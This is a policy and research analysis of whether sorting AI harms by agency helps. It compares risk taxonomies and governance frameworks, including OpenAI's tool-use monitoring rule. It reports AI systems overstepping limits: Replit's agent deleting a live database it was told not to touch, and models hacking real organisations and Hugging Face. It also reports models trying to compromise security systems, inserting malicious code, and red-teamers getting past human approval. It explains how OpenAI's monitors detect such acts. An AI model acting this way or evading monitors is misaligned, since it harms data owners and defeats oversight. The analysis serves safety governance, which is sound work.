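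Incident databases have the opposite limitation, since they record harm but not uneventful use. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed a scheme for coding reports in the AI Incident Database, which is public. Among other things, the scheme records whether a system acted without human oversight, acted under human supervision, or only advised a human who made the decision.

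From such codes, a researcher can work out what share of incidents involved highly autonomous systems, or $P(A \mid H)$. The prediction test needs the reverse, the chance of harm given a level of autonomy. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A)}$$

and the database has no figure for $P(A)$, the share of all use that is highly autonomous. Suppose that 30 of 100 recorded incidents involve such systems. If they account for 10% of use, they cause harm at nearly four times the rate of other systems. If they account for half of all use, their rate is less than half that of the others. The incident records would look the same in both cases.

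Reporting is also uneven, because people are more likely to notice and write up an agent's strange action than a clerk's bad decision after reading a chatbot's advice. Developers could fill some of the gap by publishing their own tests, but few did in the early years. Of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2024, six had public results from an outside safety evaluation and five from an internal one.

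Companies that keep complete logs can at least search the cases where nothing seemed to go wrong. After Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe, so incidents that serious were very rare in these transcripts. But in most of them, the model may never have faced a difficult goal with a forbidden shortcut, so the average rate is weak evidence of what happens when a model does face one.

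A company that already plans to drop its approval step could first drop it for a random half of its invoices, keeping the same model on both halves. Its accounts would then provide one row of the ideal table.

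## Which harms do agency categories catch that other lists miss?

Even a perfect trial in the accounts office would count only the harms that somebody had thought to put on the form. An agency-indexed category passes the coverage test if it leads people to look for harms they would have overlooked with an older list. Four cases can be used to try it out:

- A chatbot answers questions from someone who wants to make a pathogen. The person does all the laboratory work.
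- A coding agent deletes live data. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without permission.
- Thousands of companies let agents buy their office supplies. Each agent stays within its budget and permissions, but many choose the same products in the same week, and prices rise.
- A filter scores job applications, and a recruiter interviews the people with the highest scores. The filter learned from past hiring decisions and gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

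The Replit deletion really happened. The other three cases are hypothetical.

### What the older lists contain

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) sorts risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and automation, access and environmental harms. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) reproduces the narrower headings within these areas, such as material harm from false or poor information and help with code for cyberattacks or weapons. Most of the headings concern what happens when people read or use what a model writes.

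*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) covers algorithms more generally and sorts their harms into five themes, based on a review of 172 pieces of computing research. Representational harms include demeaning stereotypes, allocative harms include unfair decisions about jobs or loans, and quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups than others. The other two are interpersonal harms and harms to society.

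The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collects 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes two ways of sorting them. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system acted, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment, with "other" as a third option for each. A harm counts as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The domain scheme sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

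The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already partly uses agency within its category of malfunctions. Of the five kinds of reliability failure it lists, failures in using tools and failures among several agents are specific to agentic systems. The other three (hallucinations, basic reasoning failures and failures on unfamiliar inputs) can affect any AI system.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Dangerous capability | Misuse or accident | Type of harm | Agency |
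|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helps make a pathogen | Biological and chemical | Misuse | Illness and death | No natural place: the chatbot only answers questions |
| Coding agent deletes live data | No natural place: deleting data takes little skill | Accident | Loss of data and money | High: the agent chooses its own steps and acts directly |
| Purchasing agents move prices | No natural place: buying supplies is not a dangerous skill | No natural place: nobody misuses an agent and none malfunctions | Higher costs for buyers | Partial: it describes each agent but not the group |
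| Biased hiring filter | No natural place: scoring applications is not a dangerous skill | Accident, but an awkward fit: the filter does what it learned to do | Unfair loss of job opportunities | No natural place: the filter only produces a score |

Sorting by capability misses three of the four cases, partly because OpenAI chose its Tracked Categories to catch catastrophes, and a biased filter or a lost database is not one. Sorting by misuse or accident misses the purchasing agents, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe already explained why in 2019 when they proposed a structural perspective, so agency categories were not needed to discover that gap.

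Sorting by type of harm can cover all harms, but it gives little guidance on where to look for them. A company's data loss goes under the same heading whether a coding agent, a burglar or a burst pipe caused it.

MIT's causal scheme has a different weakness, which is that it groups a deleted database with a biased filter even though it allows 27 combinations. The pathogen case is human, intentional and post-deployment. The other three cases are most naturally classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, although someone could argue that the filter's bias arose before deployment, in its training. The combination of AI and intentional does suit some agentic harms, and would fit Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's project during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

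MIT's domain scheme covers all four cases. The purchasing agents belong under "multi-agent risks", a subdomain for harms that arise when AI agents interact, including through collusion. According to Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, MIT introduced this fairly new heading in an update that added 22 frameworks, for a total of 65. MIT's researchers had therefore reviewed 43 earlier documents without giving these risks their own heading. Some of the risks may have been in the database under other headings, but the lack of a separate one is still good evidence that the older lists contained little about agents acting on each other.

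### Microsoft's list of agent failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list in April 2025 that sorts the failures of AI agents into "novel" and "existing" ones. The team drew on its own tests, consulted colleagues across the company and interviewed outside developers of agents. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), novel failures are unique to agentic AI and have not been observed in other generative AI. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents.

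The full list, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, has 27 entries:

| | Safety | Security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Existing | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 11 | 16 | 27 |

Security failures compromise the system itself, for example by exposing its data, while safety failures typically harm users or society. One novel safety failure is loss of organisational knowledge. A company might hand its financial records to an agent, then find that nobody on staff remembers how to produce the accounts when the agent's provider goes out of business.

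Another novel safety failure occurs when an agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of people or other systems. Bryan and colleagues imagine an agent that has to keep adding entries to a database and deletes all the old ones when storage runs low. Three months after Microsoft published this example, Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database.

The match is not exact, because a shortage of space was not the problem in Lemkin's case. The real deletion might fit better under "misinterpretation of instructions" or "excessive agency", both listed as existing failures. In the example of excessive agency, a manager wants advice about an underperforming employee, and an agent with full access to the personnel system dismisses the employee without asking. If that is an existing failure and the emptied database is a novel one, the line between the groups depends heavily on judgement, and the count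 of ten novel failures is only rough.

At least five of the ten also involve several agents working together, as when one agent impersonates another. None of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics concerns the number of agents. Much of what Microsoft found to be new therefore comes from connecting agents, and a company that grades each agent separately could miss it.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another year of testing. It compares one of them to the "confused deputy", an old software problem in which a program with special authority is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. In those tests, the failure the team exploited most consistently was getting past human approval, sometimes by wearing out the people giving it. The 2025 list had already classed this as an existing failure, so the newest failures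 may not be the ones that most need attention.

### New harms and harms that are easier to notice

Microsoft's definition of "novel" compares agents only with other generative AI, and much of the novelty disappears when they are compared with people or ordinary software. One of the novel failures is an organization forgetting how to do work it has handed to agents, but a firm that outsources its bookkeeping can also forget how to do it. Another is an agent that schedules meetings to suit staff in the United States at the expense of their colleagues elsewhere, and human assistants have surely done the same.

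Bryan and colleagues list the effects of these failures separately, and most of the effects are familiar, such as bad decisions, loss of service and harm to users. Agents mostly add new ways for such harms to happen. For example, someone can impersonate an AI agent only where AI agents are in use, but if confidential files leak as a result, that harm is an old one.

This still matters somewhat under the coverage test. Someone using Microsoft's list in 2025 would have asked whether a coding model could delete a customer's data. Someone using Weidinger and colleagues' list would have checked the model for insecure or malicious code, but would have had little reason to ask about deleted data.

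However, a database administrator who had never read either list would also catch this harm. Software engineers have long kept test databases apart from live ones, made backups and limited who can delete data. Sorting by agency is useful here because it reminds AI developers to take these precautions, but the harm was already known.

Chan and colleagues make a fairly modest claim to novelty. They say their work continues research on automated decision-making, in which algorithms make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention, for example in courts and public services. They accept that automated decision-making can cause similar diffuse and long-term harms. They see two differences: underspecification, and their focus on systems that can make decisions in open-ended settings over long periods. They say earlier researchers had not concentrated on such systems because few were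 in public use.

Chan and colleagues describe a loss of collective control. This is the harm most closely tied to agency, yet even it now has a near equivalent on a general list. One of MIT's subdomains covers people handing key decisions to AI systems and losing control as a result. It is more about individuals than about communities governing themselves, but a reader who started there would probably find the problem.

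### When every agent behaves properly

The purchasing agents are the hardest case for almost every scheme, because examining any one of them reveals nothing wrong. Suppose 10,000 companies each order about 10 boxes of paper a week, and each order typically varies by one box. If $n$ is the number of companies, $\sigma$ the typical variation in one order and $\rho$ the correlation between any two companies' orders, the typical variation in the total is

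$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}$$

With no correlation, this comes to 100 boxes in a total of 100,000, which no supplier would notice. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 3,160 boxes, or more than 3% of the market. Each company's orders vary by the same amount in both cases, and the agents could have the same skills, permissions and degree of agency.

There is some reason to expect agents' choices to be correlated. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that language models make more uniform choices than people do and can concentrate demand on a few products. A model update can also shift market shares substantially. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, although nine let customers choose between providers.

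Agents that sell can also push prices up. *How language model agents reshape price competition*, a 2026 study of markets run by pricing agents, found that some agent configurations led to prices near the monopoly level, while others led to competitive prices. Competition seemed to hold up better when agents worked from summaries of past prices and could see what their rivals charged. This suggests that predicting the harm requires knowing how the market is arranged as well as how agentic each seller is.

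The harm also doesn't require very agentic systems. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how trading agents could create a bubble in an electricity market. When a price rises, agents that follow trends buy, which pushes the price up further. People can produce similar effects without AI. The same paper reports that human traders in energy markets increasingly followed one another during the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

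Directness of impact does matter here. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that agents that make purchases, rather than just recommend them, could change the shape of demand. A clerk who gets a recommendation may buy something else if the recommended paper has doubled in price. But a category that describes agents one at a time can only suggest a possible problem. To find it, a regulator would need to know how many agents are in the market, how similar they are and how they react to each other.

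### Can the older headings absorb everything?

A critic can reply that a separate category for agents is redundant because every harm from agents is a malfunction, a malicious use or a systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* largely shows that agent harms can be sorted this way. The deleted database is a malfunction. A criminal hijacking the office agent to steal money would be malicious use. The purchasing agents could count as a systemic risk because the harm comes from many companies using them at once.

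The critic is right that these cases all fit under the three existing headings, but they fit only because the headings are broad enough to group very different harms. "Malfunction" covers both a deleted database and an invented legal precedent. A lawyer can catch the invented precedent by looking it up, but the deletion has already done its damage by the time anyone reads about it. The report itself separates tool-use and multi-agent failures from those that affect all AI systems, so it still sorts by agency, but in its subcategories rather than its main headings.

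Some cases also fit more than one heading. The report discusses undesired collusion between agents under the malfunctions heading, but agents that collude to keep prices high may be doing what their owners want. The report adds that there is still little empirical evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems.

A better reply is that other concepts catch the same harms as agency. In its discussion of loss of control, the report identifies three important features of a deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access and what it is permitted to do. Anyone who had considered these before connecting an agent to Lemkin's database would have seen the danger, as would anyone who had used the list of affordances in the EU's Code of Practice. However, the report applies the three features to scenarios where nobody can regain control of an AI system, so a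 developer worried about ordinary mistakes might not think to use them.

The purchasing agents are a problem for this version too. Office paper is not critical infrastructure, and every agent has suitable access and permissions.

### What developers disclose about agents

If the older lists were enough, developers who use them should already be checking their agents for these harms. Public records suggest that few do, or at least few publish the results. In the first AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues found documentation for 47 of 67 systems but a formal safety policy for only 13.

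For the next edition, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, or 1,350 in all. They found nothing public for 227 (17%). For the eight items about safety, evaluation and social impact, they found nothing in 135 of 240 cases (56%). Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

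A developer may have tested the underlying model thoroughly and still know little about the agent. Staufer and colleagues argue that behaviour critical to safety also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. Only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had a system card (a published safety report) for the agent itself. According to the index's *Further Details* page, those four were also the only ones among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy to disclose any safety evaluation of the agent. The 13 also include Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity that works through a task without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing.

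Responsibility is sometimes divided so that nobody sees the whole system. For example, HubSpot sells a service that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model.

Unpublished tests may exist, and only four of the 30 agents' developers gave substantive comments when the researchers contacted them. The two editions also used different criteria, so their figures do not show a trend. Still, the index is good evidence that sorting by agency makes a gap easier to notice. Someone who sorted by capability would find long reports on the models behind many of these products and could reasonably assume they covered the products too.

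### What sorting by agency leaves out

The pathogen case may be the deadliest of the four, and it involves almost no agency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Letting a model operate laboratory equipment might increase the danger, but a determined person can carry out its instructions by hand.

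Dangerous advice is a more everyday example. The same report mentions a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Directness of impact is low here because a person reads the answer and decides what to do, but that person may be frightened, alone and unable to tell good advice from bad. Weidinger and colleagues' heading for harm from poor information fits the case well, while the four characteristics of agency barely account for it.

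Microsoft's list has a similar limit. Bryan and colleagues say they leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model unless being part of an agent adds something new. This is sensible for a list about agents, but a company that used only this list would miss most of what can go wrong with a chatbot.

Microsoft's list covers bias only partially. It includes agents that absorb a user's prejudices through their memory, and the agent that favours American staff. The hiring filter has no memory of its users and makes no plans, so neither entry describes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't cover the filter either, because it concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered. Shelby and colleagues' theme of allocative harm fits the filter exactly.

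The filter would become somewhat more agentic if the company let it reject applicants without a recruiter. Its scores would be just as biased as before, but nobody would review the good applications it scored low. Someone sorting harms by agency might notice the filter only then, even though women had already been losing interviews because of it.

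## Does sorting by agency change what anyone does to reduce risk?

The decision test is whether knowing how agentic an AI system is leads anyone to choose different safeguards. A company could know this about each of its systems and still use the same safeguards for all of them. One way to apply the test is to compare the safeguards chosen for two systems that are equally capable but differ in agency, and then for two that are equally agentic but differ in capability.

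### Two pairs of systems

The first pair is the chat assistant and the office agent, which use the same model. For the second pair, suppose the company gives the office agent a much stronger model but doesn't change its instructions, accounts or permissions. By Chan and colleagues' definitions, the agent would be slightly more agentic because it could plan further ahead and fill in more gaps in its instructions, but its impact on the world would be no more direct.

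A careful company would probably respond like this:

| Safeguard | Chat assistant becomes office agent | Office agent gets a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval steps | Decide which payments still need a clerk's approval | Little change at first; perhaps fewer approvals once the model proves reliable |
| Reversibility | Hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it | No change, because the money is equally hard to recover |
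| Access limits | Allow only known suppliers and cap the amounts | Isolate the agent better if the model could get around the limits |
| Monitoring | Watch what the agent does as well as what it writes | Also look for attempts to evade the controls |
| Who may use the model | No change | Restrict access if the model could help with something like a cyberattack |

A capability test would prompt none of the changes in the middle column, because the model gets the same score in both jobs. But capability largely determines who should be able to use the model at all. A criminal can use a chat window to get help writing malware, so taking away the model's access to the bank would not prevent this.

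Access limits and monitoring depend on both a system's agency and its capability. A payment cap is pointless for a system that cannot pay anyone, and it gives less protection against a system that can hack the payment software.

### Capability as a ceiling

Researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil published a procedure for making such choices in July 2026. *Separating Capability from Permission* adds this procedure to a review process that the company had already used for AI projects for two years. The procedure uses five-level scales for capability and allowed autonomy.

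| Level | Capability (C1 to C5) | People's role at the same level of allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when someone asks for it | Do the task, calling on the system as needed |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to give advice | Give instructions and take every action themselves |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task | Supervise the system's actions |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Set goals and limits beforehand and deal with exceptions |
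| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts as it goes | Set policies |

Reviewers start with capability, which sets a ceiling. A system at C3 can have at most A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, using the company's existing questionnaire, and choose a lower level of autonomy if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. With $c$ for the capability level, $R(a)$ for the risk at autonomy level $a$ and $R_{\max}$ for the most risk the company will accept, the highest level it can allow is

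$$a^* = \max\{a \le c : R(a) \le R_{\max}\}$$

ExxonMobil has applied the procedure to two systems. One repairs data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", it locates a gap, reads the logs to work out the cause and runs a job that fills in the missing data. Reviewers rated the system C4 but allowed it only A3, because a bad repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data. A supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The software also limits how many times the agent can repeat a step, and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

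The other system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 reports to review each year. It searches the reports, reads equipment drawings and calculates what size equipment a well needs. Reviewers rated it C3 and allowed A2, so it gives advice and people take all the actions. Its output is hard to check against independent facts, and nobody can undo the mistake after a crew installs the wrong equipment underground.

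Capability set the ceiling for each system, but both ended up one level lower because of what a mistake would do and whether anyone could catch or reverse it.

The sensor system is also a real example of the first pair. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes an alternative in which the same system runs at A2, recommending repairs for staff to carry out. ExxonMobil could move it between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability. At A3 the company needs approval steps and a reliable way to reverse a repair, whereas at A2 it depends more on staff noticing bad advice.

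This is good evidence that the right safeguards depend on how much autonomy a system is permitted, but weaker evidence that the autonomy levels changed anything. ExxonMobil's questionnaire already included questions about risk, and engineers have long restricted who can run jobs on important databases. They might well have required approval for repairs without rating the system C4 or A3. The paper does not compare the decisions with ones made under the old process, or report how many accidents the restrictions prevented.

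The capability scale also includes a good deal of agency. A person has to ask a C3 system to "analyze this dataset", but a C4 system can start from a request for a market report and find the data itself. Chan and colleagues call this underspecification. The other scale covers directness of impact, but neither covers how persistently a system pursues its goal.

A ceiling based on capability can be too strict for simple machines. The paper gives isolated manufacturing systems as an example of C1, so the ceiling would limit them to A1, where agents act only when a person calls on them. Yet many factory robots run safely for hours without an operator because they are predictable, not because they can plan.

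### When autonomy raises the tier

ExxonMobil's procedure limits a system's autonomy when its capability is low. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) instead proposes restricting who can use highly autonomous systems. It describes three tiers. Almost anyone could use Tier 1 systems, which are for learning. Users of Tier 2 systems, which are for research and development, might have to register and prove their identity. Only vetted organisations could use Tier 3 systems, and developers would not publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

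Regulators or a standards body would rate each system on capability ($C$), autonomy ($A$), how serious the consequences are in its field of use ($D$), and its purpose and safety record ($S$). Each rating points to a tier, and the highest one wins:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or modify its own deployment. Level 3 is for systems that work for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. A rating of 3 or 4 counts in favor of placing a system in Tier 3, even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

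The office agent is at level 3. If its model belonged in Tier 2, the chat assistant could stay there while the office agent moved up to Tier 3. That would change who may use the system, the one safeguard that agency did not affect in the accounts office.

But people can get around the rule if a model's weights are published. Suppose a developer releases the model as a chat assistant in Tier 2 and lets people download it. Anyone could then connect it to email and bank accounts and have a Tier 3 agent without applying for access. Toh and Jain are aware of this, since they list "wrap in agent + tools" among the things people do with downloaded models. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200.

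Regulators could avoid the problem by rating a model's weights according to the most autonomous system anyone could build from them, but that rating would be another measure of capability because it would depend on what the model can do. Rating by autonomy works better for finished products that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can control which tools the products have and withdraw access later.

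The rule is also rather strict. Toh and Jain would put any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3, alongside systems for defence and critical infrastructure, so a small firm might have to pass the same vetting to automate paying its electricity bill.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* also has three tiers, but they determine which controls an organisation applies to its own agents. Users first complete a checklist of agency, which asks whether the system has a goal, perceives and affects its environment, works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a stopping point. The answers only help users understand what kind of system they have and don't affect its tier.

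The tier depends instead on the user's role, on the scale that Feng and colleagues devised, and on twelve other ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high). These include how far the agent's actions are reversible, how many systems it can reach, how long it keeps information in memory and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts a system in the top tier, as does a user who only observes. The reasoning is that several safe features should not cancel out a dangerous one. If a system scores 3 on one item and 1 on the other eleven, its average is only

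$$\frac{3 + 11 \times 1}{12} \approx 1.17$$

The lowest tier calls for basic controls such as documentation and activity logs. The middle tier adds closer monitoring and a way to shut the agent down. In the top tier, an organisation should monitor the system continuously, report to regulators and have outsiders validate the system, and its board may have to approve the deployment.

ARC therefore distinguishes the two jobs in the accounts office without the word "agency". The chat assistant only advises, so it scores 1 for authority to act. The office agent has full authority to carry out transactions, so it scores 3, which puts it in the top tier.

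In the examples in ARC's scoring guide, an agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 for authority to act and lands in the middle tier, while a tool that only advises people lands in the top tier because it handles regulated data. The example scores are meant to be typical rather than exact, and ARC admits that different users may score the same system differently. This inconsistency matters because one rating can decide whether a company needs outside validation.

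In the second pair, replacing a weak model with a strong one would leave the office agent's tier unchanged, because none of the twelve ratings measures the underlying model's skill. ARC tells users to reassess a system when its capabilities change, but it has no place to record the difference. A company that used only ARC could miss the changes in the last column of the first table.

Both proposals draw on Chan and colleagues for the idea that more agency means more harm. Chan and colleagues argued for this idea and asked other researchers to measure it, but ARC credits them with having shown that the likelihood and severity of harms increase with agency. These tiers therefore apply the idea without adding evidence for it.

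### OpenAI's rule for monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rule that depends on capability and access together (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The rule followed a July incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026) and early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools for any purpose.

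| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable than Sol | Not required | Not required |
| As capable as Sol, or more | Not required | Required in reinforcement learning and evaluations |
| Astra | Not required | Required for every use |

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If they find something worrying, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events. They look for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

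Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for inference (running a model to produce output), but only for the inference that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which would be the figure only if OpenAI monitored all inference. If 60% of Astra's inference involved tools, for example, monitoring would add 12% to total inference compute, compared with 20% if the rule covered everything.

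The rule passes the decision test whether the tools or the model changes. Giving Astra tools changes what OpenAI has to do and spend, even though the model is the same. A more capable model can also trigger monitoring when the tools are the same. The decision therefore depends on both $C$ and $D$, and a company that recorded only one of them could not follow the rule.

OpenAI's other responses similarly mixed the two. It first paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its earlier statement about Astra, OpenAI had already responded to rising capability by announcing isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access for its more capable models.

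A rule like this works only if the company estimates capability correctly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had left a model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring all tool use by every model would avoid that mistake but cost more.

In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways such a model could cause severe harm, and the company responded differently to each. People might misuse it to attack others, so OpenAI first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The model might also take unauthorised actions on its own, so OpenAI relied on training it to respect limits and on monitoring that can stop a task. If that happens in ChatGPT or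 the programming tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

OpenAI reported encouraging results from the training. In one test without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. But Astra attacked outsiders in about a third of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises, though it often seemed to realise they were artificial. Even so, OpenAI has good reason not to treat one perfect score as a substitute for monitoring.

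OpenAI's system card for Astra calls alignment the main way to prevent misbehaviour, with monitoring as a further layer. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its products and describes the cost as significant. The system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitoring may be losing some of its value as models improve.

OpenAI has not yet settled how these practices fit into its rules. The company said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but it still judged Astra by the existing version. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new practices as work in progress. No new Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May, explains how the company meets legal requirements and does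 not replace the Preparedness Framework.

The most recent statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* from November, suggests that the revised version may give more weight to where a model is running. It groups safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment, which is closest to the deployment view. It emphasises sandboxes in research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once the public can use it.

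### Thresholds and bans

OpenAI's rule makes agentic uses more expensive, but a regulator applying Chan and colleagues' proposed threshold would bar highly agentic systems from sectors such as energy and health care.

Whether a threshold barred ExxonMobil's sensor system from the energy sector would depend on what the regulator counted. The system can plan open-ended work from a brief request, so a threshold based on those characteristics might bar it. A supervisor approves its consequential actions, so a threshold based on directness of impact might allow it. ExxonMobil could also comply with the second kind of threshold by moving the system from A3 to A2, without replacing the model. A threshold that covered only direct action would not affect the oil-field system, because ExxonMobil already limits that system to giving advice.

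This does not make a threshold redundant. In ExxonMobil's procedure, the company chooses $R_{\max}$, the maximum risk it will accept. That is reasonable when a mistake would mainly damage the company's own data, but less so when it could harm people who live near a refinery or depend on a hospital. A legal threshold would have the most effect on companies willing to put other people at risk. A rule based on capability might not cover these companies, since even a fairly weak agent can send a patient home too early.

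Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents in any sector. Other schemes would treat such systems quite differently:

| Approach | Response to the highest level of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Do not build it |
| ARC | Apply the strictest controls, possibly including board approval |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | Allow it if the system is capable enough, the risk is acceptable and the organisation takes responsibility |
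| Toh and Jain | Restrict it to vetted organisations |

A rule based only on dangerous capabilities might not restrict such a system at all if its model were weak. So the ban clearly passes the decision test, if somebody adopts it. But passing means only that a decision changes, and the new decision could still be a bad one. To know whether a ban would prevent more harm than it caused, people would need better evidence about how often these systems go wrong and what benefits they bring.

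The four approaches also define the highest level differently. Mitchell and colleagues define it by whether the agent can write and run its own code, while ARC defines it by whether the user can only watch. An office agent that paid suppliers without approval, using only its original payment tool, would be in ARC's top tier but outside the ban. A coding agent in a sealed test environment might fall under the ban even though it could do little damage there.

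### Official rules for agents

Few of these proposals are legally binding. According to ARC, the most influential official frameworks as of July 2026 were either voluntary or not written with agents in mind. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to map, measure and manage their risks and to set up governance for doing so. A companion document lists risks that generative AI creates or worsens. Both documents cover a much wider range of AI systems than agents.

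The EU's AI Act is binding and sorts systems into four levels of risk, but lawmakers wrote it before agents were common. The Code of Practice partly addresses agents, but only for developers of the most advanced models.

ARC reports that the US Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of models explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank's payment system counts as agentic, this guidance does not apply to it, although other laws still do. Here the label changes what the rules require, but for the worse, because it can remove a system from existing guidance before anyone has written a replacement.

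In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed research on levels of autonomy and recommended that the department abandon them. The board thought the levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how it worked with its operators. They also implied that a machine could have one level for a whole mission, when people and machines often divide the work differently from one moment to the next.

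The board wanted designers to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines, taking into account the phase of the mission and the people involved at each level of command. It was therefore as interested in autonomy as those who use levels, but it objected that a single number helps designers little with their decisions.

The office agent has the same problem. It might pay the electricity bill without asking anyone, ask a clerk about a new supplier and only draft a letter to the tax office. A single A3 rating for the whole system would not describe any of these tasks very well. ExxonMobil can partly avoid this by giving separate workflows different levels, which it says it may do as parts of the oil-field system become easier to verify. But as a company assigns levels to smaller pieces of work, the levels become more like a list of what the agent may do.

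### Would a plain list do as well?

Instead of rating an agent's agency, a company could write down its permissions, its tools and how long it may work without a check. If $x$ is this list and $g$ is the rule for turning the list into a rating, then $A = g(x)$. Any decision $d$ that depends on the rating can be written as

$$d(A) = d(g(x))$$

so somebody who has the list and knows the rule can always reach the same decision without the rating. The reverse does not hold, because two different lists may produce the same rating. An agent that edits code in a system that saves every version and an agent that makes payments with a clerk's approval could both be at A3. The first needs reliable backups, whereas the second needs a clerk who actually reads the invoices.

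The frameworks in use mostly support this conclusion. ARC leaves its agency checklist out of the tier and uses more specific ratings. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised in early August to monitor across "agentic applications" of Astra. In its later announcement, OpenAI described the requirement as covering all inference of Astra with tools. The later wording is easier to apply, because an engineer can see immediately whether a model has tools but might have to argue about whether an application is agentic.

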